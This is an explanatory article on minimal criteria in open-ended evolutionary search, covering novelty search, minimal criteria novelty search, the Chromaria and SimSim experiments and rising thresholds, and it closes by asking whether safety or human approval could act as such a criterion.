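# Minimal Criteria in Open-Ended Search, and Whether They Can Carry Safety or Human Approval

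## What a minimal criterion is

A minimal criterion is a pass/fail test that determines which candidates in an evolutionary search are eligible to have offspring. Passing by a wide margin earns a candidate nothing extra. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, proposed the idea in 2010 as an addition to a method called novelty search. Since then it has been used mainly in open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new kinds of results instead of settling on one answer.

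Evolutionary search borrows its procedure from biology. A program starts with a population of candidates, which might be drawings, pieces of code or neural networks that steer robots. It runs each candidate, records what happened, picks some as parents (selection), and copies them with small random changes (variation) to make the next population. It often repeats this for thousands of rounds. These searches differ mostly in how they select parents, because selection determines which candidates the search builds on. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) argues that the standard conditions for evolution, which are variation, heredity and selection, are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for the open-ended kind. Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros described similar limits in practice in a 2017 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly.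 They complained that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge or get stuck, and that even those built for creative divergence soon stop producing anything new.

### Objective functions and deception

Evolutionary algorithms usually select parents by an objective function, a score that measures progress towards a goal. Candidates with higher scores breed. This works well when every step towards the goal raises the score, but it can fail badly when a necessary step lowers it, which researchers call deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move, but it doesn't free them. The move that works is pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards.

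Their main test case was a maze. A simulated robot, steered by a small neural network, has a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. The objective function is

$$f = b_f - d_g,$$

where $d_g$ is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and $b_f$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. The maze has a dead end that runs up close to the goal. A robot that drives into it scores well, and its offspring go on scoring well only if they stay there, since any way out begins by moving away from the goal. On the harder of two mazes, the search that followed this score reached the goal in 3 of 40 runs. Picking parents at random managed it in 4.

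The search had discarded its stepping stones, the intermediate candidates from which a later, more valuable one descends. Robots partway along the long route scored badly, so they left no offspring. Someone looking at a maze from above can see the trap, but nobody has that view of an ambitious problem. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the right intermediate steps.

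### Novelty search

Their remedy was to drop the objective altogether. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that selects candidates for behaving differently from those already seen. It needs a behaviour description, which is a short list of numbers recording what a candidate did; in the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is then the mean distance from its behaviour to those of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

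$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart two behaviour descriptions are, and the experimenter sets $k$ by trial and error. (The printed formula starts its sum at $i=0$, which would give one term too many; the surrounding text describes the plain mean.) The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel enough when they first appeared. The archive keeps regions that the search has already covered unrewarding, even after the robots that covered them have left the population.

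On the hard maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, although its score does not depend on the goal. Once a few robots had ended up in the dead end, finishing there was no longer new, so the search rewarded robots that finished elsewhere.

The search's success depends heavily on how behaviour is described. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a trial, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, did no significant harm. Most attempts to make the final position less precise, by laying a grid over the maze and recording only the robot's square, did no significant harm either. A very coarse grid of sixteen squares made the search about three times slower, but it still succeeded. When they described each robot by its objective score alone, however, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. Under that description, two robots on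 opposite sides of the maze count as having done the same thing if they are equally far from the goal. A description can apparently be long or crude without much damage, as long as it distinguishes behaviours that can lead to the goal from dead ends.

Novelty search has a second weakness, which motivates the minimal criterion. Its success in the maze depended partly on the outer walls, which limited where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs (objective-driven search did no better, with 2). Outside the maze, a robot can always find somewhere new to stop without any skill at navigating mazes.

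### The criterion and the argument from biology

A minimal criterion limits a search through the selection rule instead of the environment. In the open maze, it might replace the missing wall by requiring the robot to finish inside. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) define the criterion in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* as "the minimal function an organism must perform for its lineage to continue".

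The test can be written as a function $C(x)$ that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The viable set is everything that would pass, $V = \{x : C(x) = 1\}$. Often the test checks whether a measured quantity $m(x)$ reaches some threshold, in which case selection may use $C(x)$ but must ignore $m(x)$ itself.

Meeting a minimal criterion can either make a candidate eligible for further selection or guarantee it offspring. In minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS), which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010, candidates that pass then undergo selection by novelty. In Chromaria, a simulated world in which a creature must settle on ground whose colours resemble its own, every creature that passes gets an offspring when its turn comes.

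Lehman and Stanley start from biology. To continue its line, an organism must survive long enough to reproduce. Organisms do this in very different ways, and one way need not displace another, as grass and grasshoppers show. Viewed broadly, the history of life looks like a growing collection of different ways to meet the same requirement. Lehman and Stanley then apply this idea to computer search, where the program copies the candidates. The candidates don't need to be able to replicate themselves, so the experimenter can choose any requirement for them all to meet.

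They draw support from biologists who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity. Stephen Jay Gould, for instance, held that life drifted away from a minimum complexity, that of the simplest cell that can reproduce, and that the most complex forms became more complex as a by-product of this drift. On this view, strong selection can even hinder the growth of complexity, since it eliminates every departure from what currently works best.

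That is one of several readings of evolution, as its proponents acknowledge. Lehman and Stanley call the underlying view in biology controversial and concede that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty. Soros and colleagues write that the pass/fail picture need not replace the one based on fitness. Pugh and colleagues (2016) write in *Quality Diversity* that evolution both diversifies and optimises, with the fiercest competition inside each niche. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise describe one process that improves fitness and another that generates variety, and add that the standard theory also includes non-adaptive processes such as genetic drift. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in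 general optimise.

The pass/fail reading deliberately ignores how much an organism reproduces. An animal that raises ten young and an animal that raises one both pass, but the first contributes more to the next generation, and Darwin's theory depends heavily on that difference. This is an obvious problem for the reading as an account of nature, but it probably doesn't matter much to someone choosing a test for a search. Although the idea came from biology, the test should be judged by what searches produce when they use it.

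### A walking robot that must not fall

Minimal criteria are easy to confuse with other devices that set a standard to meet. Lehman and Stanley's second experiment is a convenient test case for telling them apart. It used a simulated two-legged robot whose only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial ended after fifteen simulated seconds or when the robot fell. Walkers evolved by selecting for distance covered 2.88 metres on average, compared with 4.04 metres for those evolved by novelty search, which used the robot's position at each second as the behaviour description.

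In that experiment, falling ended a robot's trial but did not bar it from having offspring. Under novelty search, a robot that fell in a new way could still be a parent. So "must not fall" was a rule of the trial, not a minimal criterion. To make it one, the experimenter would allow only robots still upright after fifteen seconds to reproduce.

This example uses five invented robots. One stands still for the whole trial. Two shuffle in the same style, one covering one metre and the other two. A strider covers ten metres, and a sprinter covers twelve but falls in the last second.

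| Selection rule | Who may breed |
|---|---|
| Objective function: distance | Sprinter first, then strider, faster shuffler, slower shuffler, stander |
| Distance, subject to staying upright | Strider first, then faster shuffler, slower shuffler, stander; sprinter excluded |
| Best distance within each style of gait | Stander, faster shuffler, strider and sprinter, with no order among them; slower shuffler loses its place |
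| Minimal criterion: upright at fifteen seconds | Stander, both shufflers and strider, with no order among them; sprinter excluded |

An objective function ranks everybody, and here the fall doesn't lower the sprinter's rank. A minimal criterion can also be based on distance, such as "at least five metres", but it gives no extra reward for a sixth metre. Hamidi and Deacon point out that a threshold between viable and not viable gives a search no gradient to follow. Systems sometimes combine a minimal criterion with an objective. In Avida, an older artificial world made of self-copying programs, a program has to replicate itself, which is a minimal criterion, but programs that also perform certain computations get to run through their code more often, which is a reward for doing better.

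A minimal criterion is most similar to the constraint in an optimisation problem. Such a problem has the form "maximise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le 0$", and the candidates that satisfy the constraint can be exactly the viable set. But the optimiser also ranks those candidates by $f$, and in many problems the best one lies at the limit of the constraint, as when a robot's fastest permitted gait is one that only just avoids a fall. Without $f$, any robot that stays upright is a solution, so the optimiser can stop at the first one it finds, whereas a search under a minimal criterion continues.

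Hamidi and Deacon blur this line a little by likening an animal's drives to minimal criteria. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Formally, that is a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which an agent maximises a reward while keeping some expected cost under a limit. The limit applies to an average, so if foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death a day and the budget is 1 per cent, an animal that forages every day exceeds the budget, but one that decides each day by tossing a coin meets it. The minimal criterion for the walking robots allows no such averaging, because each robot passes or fails on its own trial.

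What Pugh and colleagues call quality diversity algorithms divide the space of behaviours into niches and compare quality scores within each niche to find the best performer. MAP-Elites, a well-known example, keeps the best performer in each cell of a grid. The two shufflers share a niche, so the faster one displaces the slower, whereas under the minimal criterion both may breed. The sprinter keeps its place because it is the best in its niche, however poor the niche as a whole may be. A minimal criterion can instead empty a whole region of behaviour, since no sprinter may breed if every sprinting gait ends in a fall.

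A minimal criterion is a loose constraint in the sense that it removes some candidates and leaves the rest unranked. Even a test that almost nothing passes is loose in this sense, provided that it treats the few that pass alike. The test can still influence where the search goes next. Suppose each robot that passes gets two offspring, and nine in ten of the stander's offspring stay upright but only one in ten of the strider's (the numbers are again invented). The stander then has 1.8 surviving offspring on average and the strider 0.2. Within a few generations the population is mostly standing still, though no rule ranked standing above striding. This is one reason to pair the criterion with something like novelty, which rewards robots for behaving differently from the others.

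The test may also remove stepping stones, candidates that would have led to better ones. Lehman and Stanley describe how novelty search might get a robot walking. The search first collects different ways of falling over, and when those run out, the only way left to be new is to stay up a little longer. Random starting controllers tend to fall, so a rule against falling, applied from the first round, would reject nearly all of them before the search could build on them.

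A rule against falling is already a small safety requirement. Could "safe" or "a person approved this" also serve as the pass/fail test, even as the search keeps producing kinds of things that nobody had in mind when the test was written? Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether an open-ended search can be constrained so that its products are safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, suggest both building safety constraints into searches that use minimal criteria and having people filter what the search may build on.

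## Adding a pass/fail test to novelty search

Minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) differs from novelty search only in giving a score of zero to any candidate that fails the test, however new its behaviour is. Lehman and Stanley tried it on two navigation tasks in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), one of them the maze with its outer wall opened.

### The algorithm

Each round has four steps:

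1. The program runs every candidate and records its behaviour description and whether it passed the test.
2. It gives each failure a novelty score of zero and overwrites its behaviour description with a dummy value.
3. It scores each candidate that passed by novelty as usual, from the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours.
4. It favours the highest scorers as parents and fills the next population with mutated copies of them.

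If $C(x)$ is the test and $\rho(x)$ the novelty of candidate $x$, the score that selection uses is

$$s(x) = C(x)\,\rho(x).$$

Failing the test sets the novelty score to zero, but passing doesn't raise it, so passing doesn't guarantee offspring. A robot that passes but stops exactly where its $k$ nearest neighbours stopped has a novelty of zero and does no better than one that fails. Failures also stay out of the archive because their score is zero.

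The dummy value looks like bookkeeping, but it matters. Novelty depends on neighbours, so a failure left at its real position would still change the scores of the robots around it. A crowd of robots that had stopped just outside the maze would make the floor just inside it look well explored. The dummy has to lie far from any real behaviour, or it will cause the same trouble somewhere else. (Leaving failures out of the neighbour calculation altogether would avoid the problem too.)

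### A worked example

In a simplified example, the maze is a corridor that runs from 0 to 10 and opens onto empty space beyond 10. Five robots finish at positions 1, 2, 3, 9 and 40. Novelty is the mean distance to the two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$), the archive is empty, and the minimal criterion is to finish at 10 or below.

| Final position | Nearest neighbours | Novelty | Passes? | MCNS score |
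|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 and 2 | 6.5 | Yes | 6.5 |
| 40 | 9 and 3 | 34 | No | 0 |

Plain novelty search strongly favours the robot at 40, which has driven off into the open. Under the criterion, that robot scores zero and the one at 9 leads. The dummy keeps failed robots from lowering the scores of nearby robots that meet the criterion. If two more robots had failed by stopping at 11, and had kept their real positions, the score of the robot at 9 would have dropped from 6.5 to 2.

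The gap widens in the next round. Suppose the first five robots stay on record and one of the offspring drives to 70. Its neighbours are now at 40 and 9, so its novelty is 45.5, which is more than its parent's. Robots can keep scoring higher by driving further out, which takes no new skill. Under the criterion, a newcomer can score at most 4, by finishing at position 10, and that maximum tends to fall as the corridor fills up. MCNS relies on the easy kinds of novelty running out in this way, because the remaining unexplored floor in a real maze tends to lie round corners, and a robot has to get better at navigating to reach it.

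A criterion that marks out the same area as a wall is not quite a substitute for it, because the criterion ends the line of any robot that fails it, whereas a wall only changes the robot's move. A real wall at 10 would have stopped the fifth robot there. That robot would have scored 4, just ahead of the robot at 9 (which would then score 3.5), and its offspring could have learned to turn round. Under the criterion, it scores nothing. The criterion can also be looser than the wall. If it checks only the final position, a robot that leaves the maze and comes back will pass.

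### When nothing passes yet

If every candidate in the population fails, they all score zero, and selection picks parents at random until a candidate passes. A robot that misses the criterion by a centimetre scores the same as one that never moves. *Constrained Surprise Search for Content Generation* describes the same effect in constrained search generally, where giving every member the minimum score results in random search when the whole population breaks the constraints.

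How much this matters depends on how often a random candidate passes. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes and colleagues (2013) evolved controllers for five simulated robots that have to share a charging station with room for only one. Each robot starts with enough energy for between 100 and 200 seconds, depending on how fast it drives. They tested each controller in ten simulations and estimated that about 1 per cent of random controllers keep at least one robot alive to the end in at least one of the ten.

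If this were the minimal criterion, a random starting population of 500 would contain about five controllers that pass, and the chance of it containing none would be below 1 per cent, so the search could start by itself. If the criterion were instead that at least two of the five robots survive on average, a passing controller would have a fitness score (the value of the objective function) of at least 0.36, because survival counts for nine tenths of the score in that task. When Gomes and colleagues ran evolution with random selection, its scores stayed below 0.2. MCNS with the harder criterion would begin as that kind of random evolution, and would probably never find a controller that passes.

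Adding requirements has a similar effect. If ten independent requirements each let half the candidates through, fewer than one candidate in a thousand meets them all. It is also hard to find a large, diverse set of passing candidates in a large search space with many constraints, as Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius point out in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*. A search may therefore get past its random phase and still have only a few similar parents.

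The usual way to avoid the random phase is to start MCNS from a seed, a candidate that already meets the criterion. The experimenter first runs a separate search whose only aim is to find a seed, then fills the first MCNS population with mutated copies of it. This moves the difficulty to the earlier search. If meeting the criterion is itself a deceptive problem, an objective function may fail to produce a seed for the same reasons it fails in the hard maze. The experimenter might then try plain novelty search to find one.

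Lehman and Stanley warn that a seed can be fragile, meaning that it meets the criterion but almost any mutation makes it fail. If only one in 200 of the seed's offspring pass, a first population of 500 will contain two or three passes on average, and about 8 per cent of the time it will contain none. The search is then random again, unless the program has kept the original seed. Even when a few offspring pass, the whole next generation descends from them, so the search begins with very little variety. A seed whose offspring mostly pass is better, even if it does nothing else especially well. An experimenter can check this with little computation before the main run by mutating the seed a few hundred times and counting the passes.

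### The two experiments of 2010

In both experiments, Lehman and Stanley compared MCNS with plain novelty search and with search by an objective function. They ran each method 100 times, with a population of 500 and a limit of 500,000 evaluations per run, enough to replace the population about a thousand times. They measured novelty against the 15 nearest neighbours.

The first task was the unenclosed maze, where a robot met the minimal criterion if it finished within the original bounds. Even a robot that hardly moves does this, so the search needed no special seed.

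In the second task, the robot had to reach two points, and the criterion was to reach the first. Random controllers are much less likely to do that, so MCNS started from a seed that Lehman and Stanley had evolved to reach it. Only robots that still reached the first point could have offspring. Novelty search could vary anything else they did, and going on to the second point was one way to do something new.

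MCNS solved both tasks more often than either of the other methods, and the differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.01$). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value does not measure how large the advantage was. With 100 runs for each method, 20 successes against 5 would be significant at that level, and so would 95 against 5. The paper plots the success rates as curves over the course of the runs, and in its summary describes MCNS only as evolving solutions "more consistently".

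The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that when a large region of the behaviour space is easy to explore but useless for the task, preventing individuals in that region from reproducing can make novelty search more reliable. Both experiments were small and used simulated robots with a known goal. Neither tested whether minimal criteria can help keep a search inventive indefinitely, as people now hope.

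### How much of the goal is in the criterion?

MCNS puts back into the selection rule some of the knowledge of the goal that novelty search leaves out. A sceptic could say that the criterion is a hint from someone who knows the answer, and that the 2010 results show only that a search does better with such a hint.

In the unenclosed maze, requiring robots to finish inside the bounds helps only because the goal is inside them, which Lehman and Stanley knew when they chose the criterion. If they had put the goal outside, the same criterion would have made the task impossible, because any robot that reached the goal would have failed.

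The hint in the two-point task is much bigger, because the criterion is half the task and the seed can already do that half. One could describe the procedure without mentioning minimal criteria: the experimenters split the problem into two stages, solved the first with a separate search, and then searched for a solution to the second while making sure the robots could still do the first. That is sensible when the stages are known, but on an ambitious problem they usually aren't, which was the original complaint against objective functions. Anyone who repeats the comparison should start every method from the same seed and count the evaluations used to evolve it.

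One defence of MCNS is that the objective-driven search also had information about the goal (in the maze, much more than the criterion gives) and did worse, so the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. A misleading objective function affects every choice of parent, whereas a criterion only excludes some candidates, and the search then selects among the rest by novelty.

To find out whether the pass/fail form matters, one would give two searches the same information about the goal and let only one of them use it as a test. Gomes and colleagues came close to doing this with their charging robots. They compared a weighted sum of novelty and fitness with a variant of MCNS that they call progressive minimal criteria novelty search. The variant uses a fitness threshold as its criterion and raises the threshold as the population improves:

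$$mc_g = mc_{g-1} + \max\big(0,\ (v_g - mc_{g-1})\cdot S\big).$$

Here $mc_g$ is the threshold in generation $g$, $v_g$ is a chosen percentile of the population's fitness (they used the median), and $S$ controls how quickly the threshold follows it (they used 0.25). A candidate at or above the threshold keeps its novelty score, and one below it gets zero. The threshold never falls. If it starts at 0 and the median fitness is 0.2, it rises to 0.05, then to 0.0875 if the median is still 0.2. Every candidate passes at the start, so the search needs no seed.

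This variant uses the goal explicitly. It also weakens the rule that passing by a wide margin gives no advantage. With the threshold at 0.25, controllers with fitness 0.9 and 0.3 are treated equally for now, but as the threshold rises, descendants that resemble the second will fail long before descendants that resemble the first. Over many generations the method steadily selects for fitness, much as an objective function would, though it still ignores differences in fitness among the candidates that pass in any one generation.

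Gomes and colleagues tested the rising threshold with two behaviour descriptions. The shorter one recorded only how many robots survived and their average energy. Plain novelty search did well with it, and its best controllers kept four or five robots alive. The longer one added the robots' average speed and their distance from the charging station. With this description, plain novelty search spent most of its effort on new combinations of speed and distance in which at most one robot survived. This is the same problem as in the open maze, except that the empty space is in the behaviour description rather than the floor plan. In 30 runs of each method, the rising threshold led to significantly higher fitness than novelty search alone under the longer description and similar fitness under the shorter one, while still finding the same broad range of behaviours.

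But the weighted sum, which was three quarters novelty and one quarter fitness, did much the same: it also improved on plain novelty search under the longer description and kept the range of behaviours. So in this task the gain seems to have come from combining novelty with some information about the goal, and there is little sign that using a test to supply that information mattered. This gives the sceptic some support, though it is only one task, and a moving threshold differs from the fixed criteria of 2010.

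Someone may also want a quality criterion for its own sake, since a large collection of useless novelties isn't worth much. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) reports searches for new house designs with and without a minimum fitness that each house had to reach. Without a minimum, the search ended with about 181 novel houses on average, but the population's average fitness was only 0.033. With a minimum of 0.1 or 0.2, it ended with about 62, and average fitness rose slowly before levelling off around halfway through the run.

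The search found about two thirds fewer novel houses with the criterion than without it, but many of the 181 found without it would presumably have failed. If fitness is never negative, at most a third of a population with an average fitness of 0.033 can score 0.1 or above. So if the 181 houses were typical of their population, at most about 60 would have passed, roughly as many as the search found with the criterion. On that assumption, which may well be wrong, the criterion removed unwanted houses and little else. Counts of novel results should therefore include only those that pass, because otherwise an unrestricted search will look more creative than it is.

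Lehman and Stanley's warning about criteria that are too strict also bears on what the designer must know. To write a useful criterion, a designer must know of some property shared by the goal and the stepping stones on at least one route to it, but doesn't need to know the route itself. Finishing inside the maze is a safe guess, but reaching the first of two points is safe only when the search starts from a robot that can already do it, because that robot's ancestors would have failed. If the guess is wrong, the criterion may cut off every route to the goal, and the designer won't see this in the scores because the search will keep finding new ways to pass.

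The charge of smuggling is much weaker when the requirement is itself part of the goal. Someone who wants only robots that stay upright, or only houses above some standard, can say so openly in the selection rule. But the 2010 results are then less encouraging than they seem. In both experiments, the criterion helped because Lehman and Stanley chose it to exclude behaviour that was irrelevant to the task. A requirement imposed for another reason, such as safety, isn't chosen to help the search, so it could exclude either useless behaviour or behaviour that the search needs to reach good results.

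## Setting how strict the test is

Lehman and Stanley gave each of their 2010 tasks a single fixed criterion, so their results don't show how strict a test should be. Finding out requires a test whose strictness the experimenter can adjust while everything else stays the same. Chromaria, a simulated world, has such a test. Soros and Stanley (2014) introduced Chromaria in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* to test four conditions that they think any open-ended process has to meet. The first is that individuals must satisfy a non-trivial minimal criterion before they reproduce. Soros and Stanley argue that evolution produces nothing interesting if the criterion is too trivial, and that the search has too little room if it is too demanding. Two years later, Soros, Cheney and Stanley explored the wide range between these extremes.

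### The matching rule

A creature in Chromaria is a small coloured picture with a neural network that controls its turning, its speed and the decision to settle. The network receives a compass heading and the colours from a 10-by-10 grid of sensors at the front of the body, half of them under the creature and half ahead of it. A creature gets one attempt at settling. If the ground matches its colours, it stays there permanently, its body becomes part of the ground for later creatures, and it joins a queue of up to 100 parents that take turns having offspring. A creature that fails or never tries disappears without offspring. In the 2016 version, newborns start on top of their parents, and any attempt in the first 25 time steps fails automatically, so a creature has to move before it can settle.

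To compare a creature with the ground, the program reduces every pixel to one of eight colours. It works out the share of each colour in the body ($p_i$) and in the patch of ground that the sensors cover ($q_i$), and adds up the differences:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} |p_i - q_i|.$$

The creature passes if $D$ is below a limit, which Soros and Stanley set at 1. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so $D$ can be at most 2, when body and ground have no colour in common. If they have a proportion $c$ of their colour in common, then $D = 2(1-c)$, so a limit of 1 requires more than half the colour to match. This is much less strict than the 87.5 per cent match implied by Soros and Stanley's description of the limit as 1 "out of 8", or a difference of 12.5 per cent.

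The 2016 experiment used thresholds of 95, 87.5 and 75 per cent. On the 2014 scale, these correspond to limits of 0.4, 1 and 2, which require a creature to share more than 80 per cent, more than half, or at least some of its colour with the ground. This reading relies on the earlier paper, because the 2016 paper doesn't give the conversion, and its text and diagram state the threshold in opposite directions. For a creature that is half magenta and half blue, on ground that is 30 per cent magenta, 40 per cent blue and 30 per cent white, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so $D = 0.6$. The creature passes the moderate and forgiving tests but fails the strict one.

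If the conversion is right, the forgiving test barely restricted creatures by colour. Most of the open ground starts out white, so a creature with a few white pixels could settle almost anywhere on it.

### Fifty worlds

Soros and colleagues ran fifty worlds from the same starting creature, each for 350,000 reproductions, which took between five and seven days. In ten of them they removed the test, so every creature had an offspring whatever it did.

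| Setting | Runs | Colour that must match (converted) | Colour bins filled, of 216 | Mean number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 95% | 10 | More than 80% | 51 | 1.34 |
| Moderate, 87.5% | 20 | More than half | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| Forgiving, 75% | 10 | Any | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | None | 216 | 12.16 |

Both measures describe the creatures' body colours. Every 250 reproductions, the program sorted the parents in the queue into 216 bins according to how much red, green and blue they contained. The third column of results counts every bin that any parent occupied during the run. Creatures in strict worlds stayed close to the magenta and blue of the first creature, while those in moderate worlds reached three and a half times as many bins. The count is cumulative, so a bin stays counted even if only one creature ever landed in it. The forgiving worlds and those without a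 test both reached the maximum, so the count can't distinguish them. Some worlds reached the maximum even though they eventually stopped changing.

The number of clusters is meant to distinguish orderly spreading from chaos. A cluster is a group of touching bins that are all occupied by parents at a single moment. Soros and colleagues point out that a value of 1 is ambiguous, because the parents could all look alike or could fill every bin. The second case can't occur here, because there are at most 100 parents and 216 bins. A rough calculation gives about a dozen clusters for 100 parents scattered over the bins at random, if bins count as touching only when they share a face. The worlds without a test were therefore close to random in colour, and the forgiving ones were approaching that. The moderate worlds had few clusters at any one time but covered most of the colours over the whole run,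 which suggests that the population moved through colour space more or less together.

It is hard to say that the moderate setting is the sweet spot between order and chaos that Soros and colleagues describe as the right balance. They saw the widest range of behaviours in the forgiving worlds, where the ground carried clear and varied colour signals. In the moderate worlds, the colours became so mixed that many creatures ignored them, moved in smooth arcs and settled once the compass showed a particular heading. On this evidence, someone who mainly wants variety would choose the forgiving setting. The case for the moderate setting depends on how much one values coherent change, which neither measure can determine.

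### Why removing the test ended in stagnation

A creature that never tries to settle has no offspring under any of the three tests, but it has as many as any other creature when there is no test. Selection then doesn't remove mutations that break the settling behaviour, so they accumulate until no creature in the breeding population tries to settle. Many creatures came to spend their lives crashing into walls. Only creatures that try to settle leave a body behind, so the world stopped changing in all ten runs.

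Soros and colleagues take this as confirmation that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. The result is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a search tends to lose an ability that its selection rule doesn't require. The parents' colours remained as scattered as ever, but settling stopped, and so did the changes it makes to the landscape.

The comparison also changed three things at once, because the worlds without a test dropped colour matching, the 25-step rule and the requirement to try to settle. Since the forgiving test required so little colour matching, much of the difference between the worlds that used it and the stagnant ones may come from the other two requirements. Extra runs in which any attempt to settle after step 25 succeeds would show how much. If those worlds kept changing, a very weak test would be enough, provided that it makes each creature do something it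 could otherwise stop doing. That would fit Soros and Stanley's view that a non-trivial criterion should involve interacting with the world.

### Strictness is not the failure rate

In Chromaria, a designer who judged the test's strictness by the share of candidates that passed would have been misled. In every setting with a test, the share of creatures that settled successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled over the run, although the threshold stayed fixed. Soros and colleagues note that a criterion can be very strict even when many creatures satisfy it.

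A test's strictness depends on what share of all the creatures the search could produce would pass, whereas the pass rate depends on the current population. Suppose that one random creature in ten thousand would pass. Once the search has found a few that do, half of their offspring might pass too, because they resemble their parents. Lineages whose offspring often fail die out sooner, which raises the rate further. A rising pass rate can therefore mean that creatures have become more capable, or that they have all become near-copies of a safe design. In the strict worlds, it probably meant some of both.

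A better way to judge strictness is to apply the test to candidates that did not evolve under it, such as random ones or fresh mutants of the seed, and to track the variety of the candidates that pass in the main run. A high pass rate with falling variety is a sign that the test is too strict.

The difficulty of meeting a fixed threshold can also change during a search. Soros and Stanley's second condition is that new individuals should create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible. They tested this in 2014 by making creatures unable to sense one another, so that only the original border and background counted as ground. The threshold was 87.5 per cent throughout. With five runs of each version in each of two worlds, they measured how widely creatures' positions varied over their lives. The average variance was 1,273 with sensing and 380 without it in one world, and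 1,579 and 625 in the other. When each settled creature adds new colours to the ground, the same threshold admits more kinds of creature over time, rather than limiting them to the early opportunities. A designer whose search stagnates under a strict test may therefore be able to let successful candidates open up new ways of passing instead of loosening the test.

The time available also affects how strict the test should be. Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run may compensate for an overly strict criterion, and that it may be better to relax the test when time is limited. This assumes that the strict search is only slow. It may instead be stuck, unable to cross from one part of the viable set to another however long it runs. The 51 bins don't show which is the case.

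### A quality floor for houses

The house-building experiments in *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* also compare using a test with using none. A simulated person, or Sim, lives for 100 time steps in a furnished room, and the room's fitness is the sum of the Sim's six needs, such as hunger, energy and fun, divided by the maximum of 60. If the Sim dies, the fitness is 0. Each setting had 20 runs of 100,000 rooms.

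Adding a floor cut the number of novel houses by about two thirds and kept mean fitness from collapsing, but the floor's height hardly mattered. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the number of houses from 62.8 to 62 and the mean fitness from 0.139 to 0.162. The floor also had little effect on the best house, which scored about 0.57 under both floors and 0.56 without one.

A gap in the scores may explain this. A dead Sim scores 0, and a living one may seldom score below 0.2. In that case both floors test only whether the Sim survives, and doubling the number did not make the test stricter. The paper doesn't give the distribution of scores, so this is a guess, but a gap is easy to check for before a run by plotting the scores of a few thousand candidates. Moving a threshold changes the viable set only if some candidates score between the old and new values. The same thing happens at the bottom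 of Chromaria's scale, where lowering the required match from 75 to 50 per cent would let in only creatures that share no colour with the ground.

The SimSim floor may also have been weaker than a proper minimal criterion. The published procedure for plain novelty search draws parents at random, half from the archive of novel houses and half from the current population. The only stated effect of the floor is that a house below it has its fitness reset to 0. If parents were still drawn at random, a failed house could be picked from the current population and breed. In any case, the mean of 0.162 was below the floor of 0.2, so a good part of the population was failing.

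In both studies, the population lost a basic ability when nothing enforced it, whether that ability was settling on the ground or keeping a Sim alive. Simple counts of variety didn't reveal the loss, because the search without a test scored at least as high on variety as any other. Tightening the test cut variety sharply in Chromaria but made no visible difference in SimSim, and only Chromaria gave any sign that a middle setting is best. The SimSim floors were perhaps too close together, or too low, to show one. The searches also differ in that SimSim's keeps an archive of novel houses, whereas Chromaria's doesn't reward novelty, so its selection depends entirely on the test.

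### Thresholds that rise during the run

If the right strictness is hard to guess, a search can start with a test that everything passes and tighten it as the population improves. Progressive MCNS does this in the charging-station experiments of Gomes and colleagues. In each generation, it compares the threshold with $v$, a chosen percentile of the population's fitness (here the median). If $v$ is higher, the threshold rises by a fraction $S$ of the difference. Suppose the threshold is 0.20, $S$ is 0.25, and the median fitness in the next three generations is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

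| Median fitness $v$ | Gap above the old threshold | Rise | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | None | 0 | 0.35 |

In the second generation the median falls but the threshold still rises, because the median is above it. In the third, the median is below the threshold, so more than half the population fails. The rule cannot lower the threshold in response, so if a population gets worse, or a lucky generation pushes the threshold up too far, the search has to recover under the stricter test.

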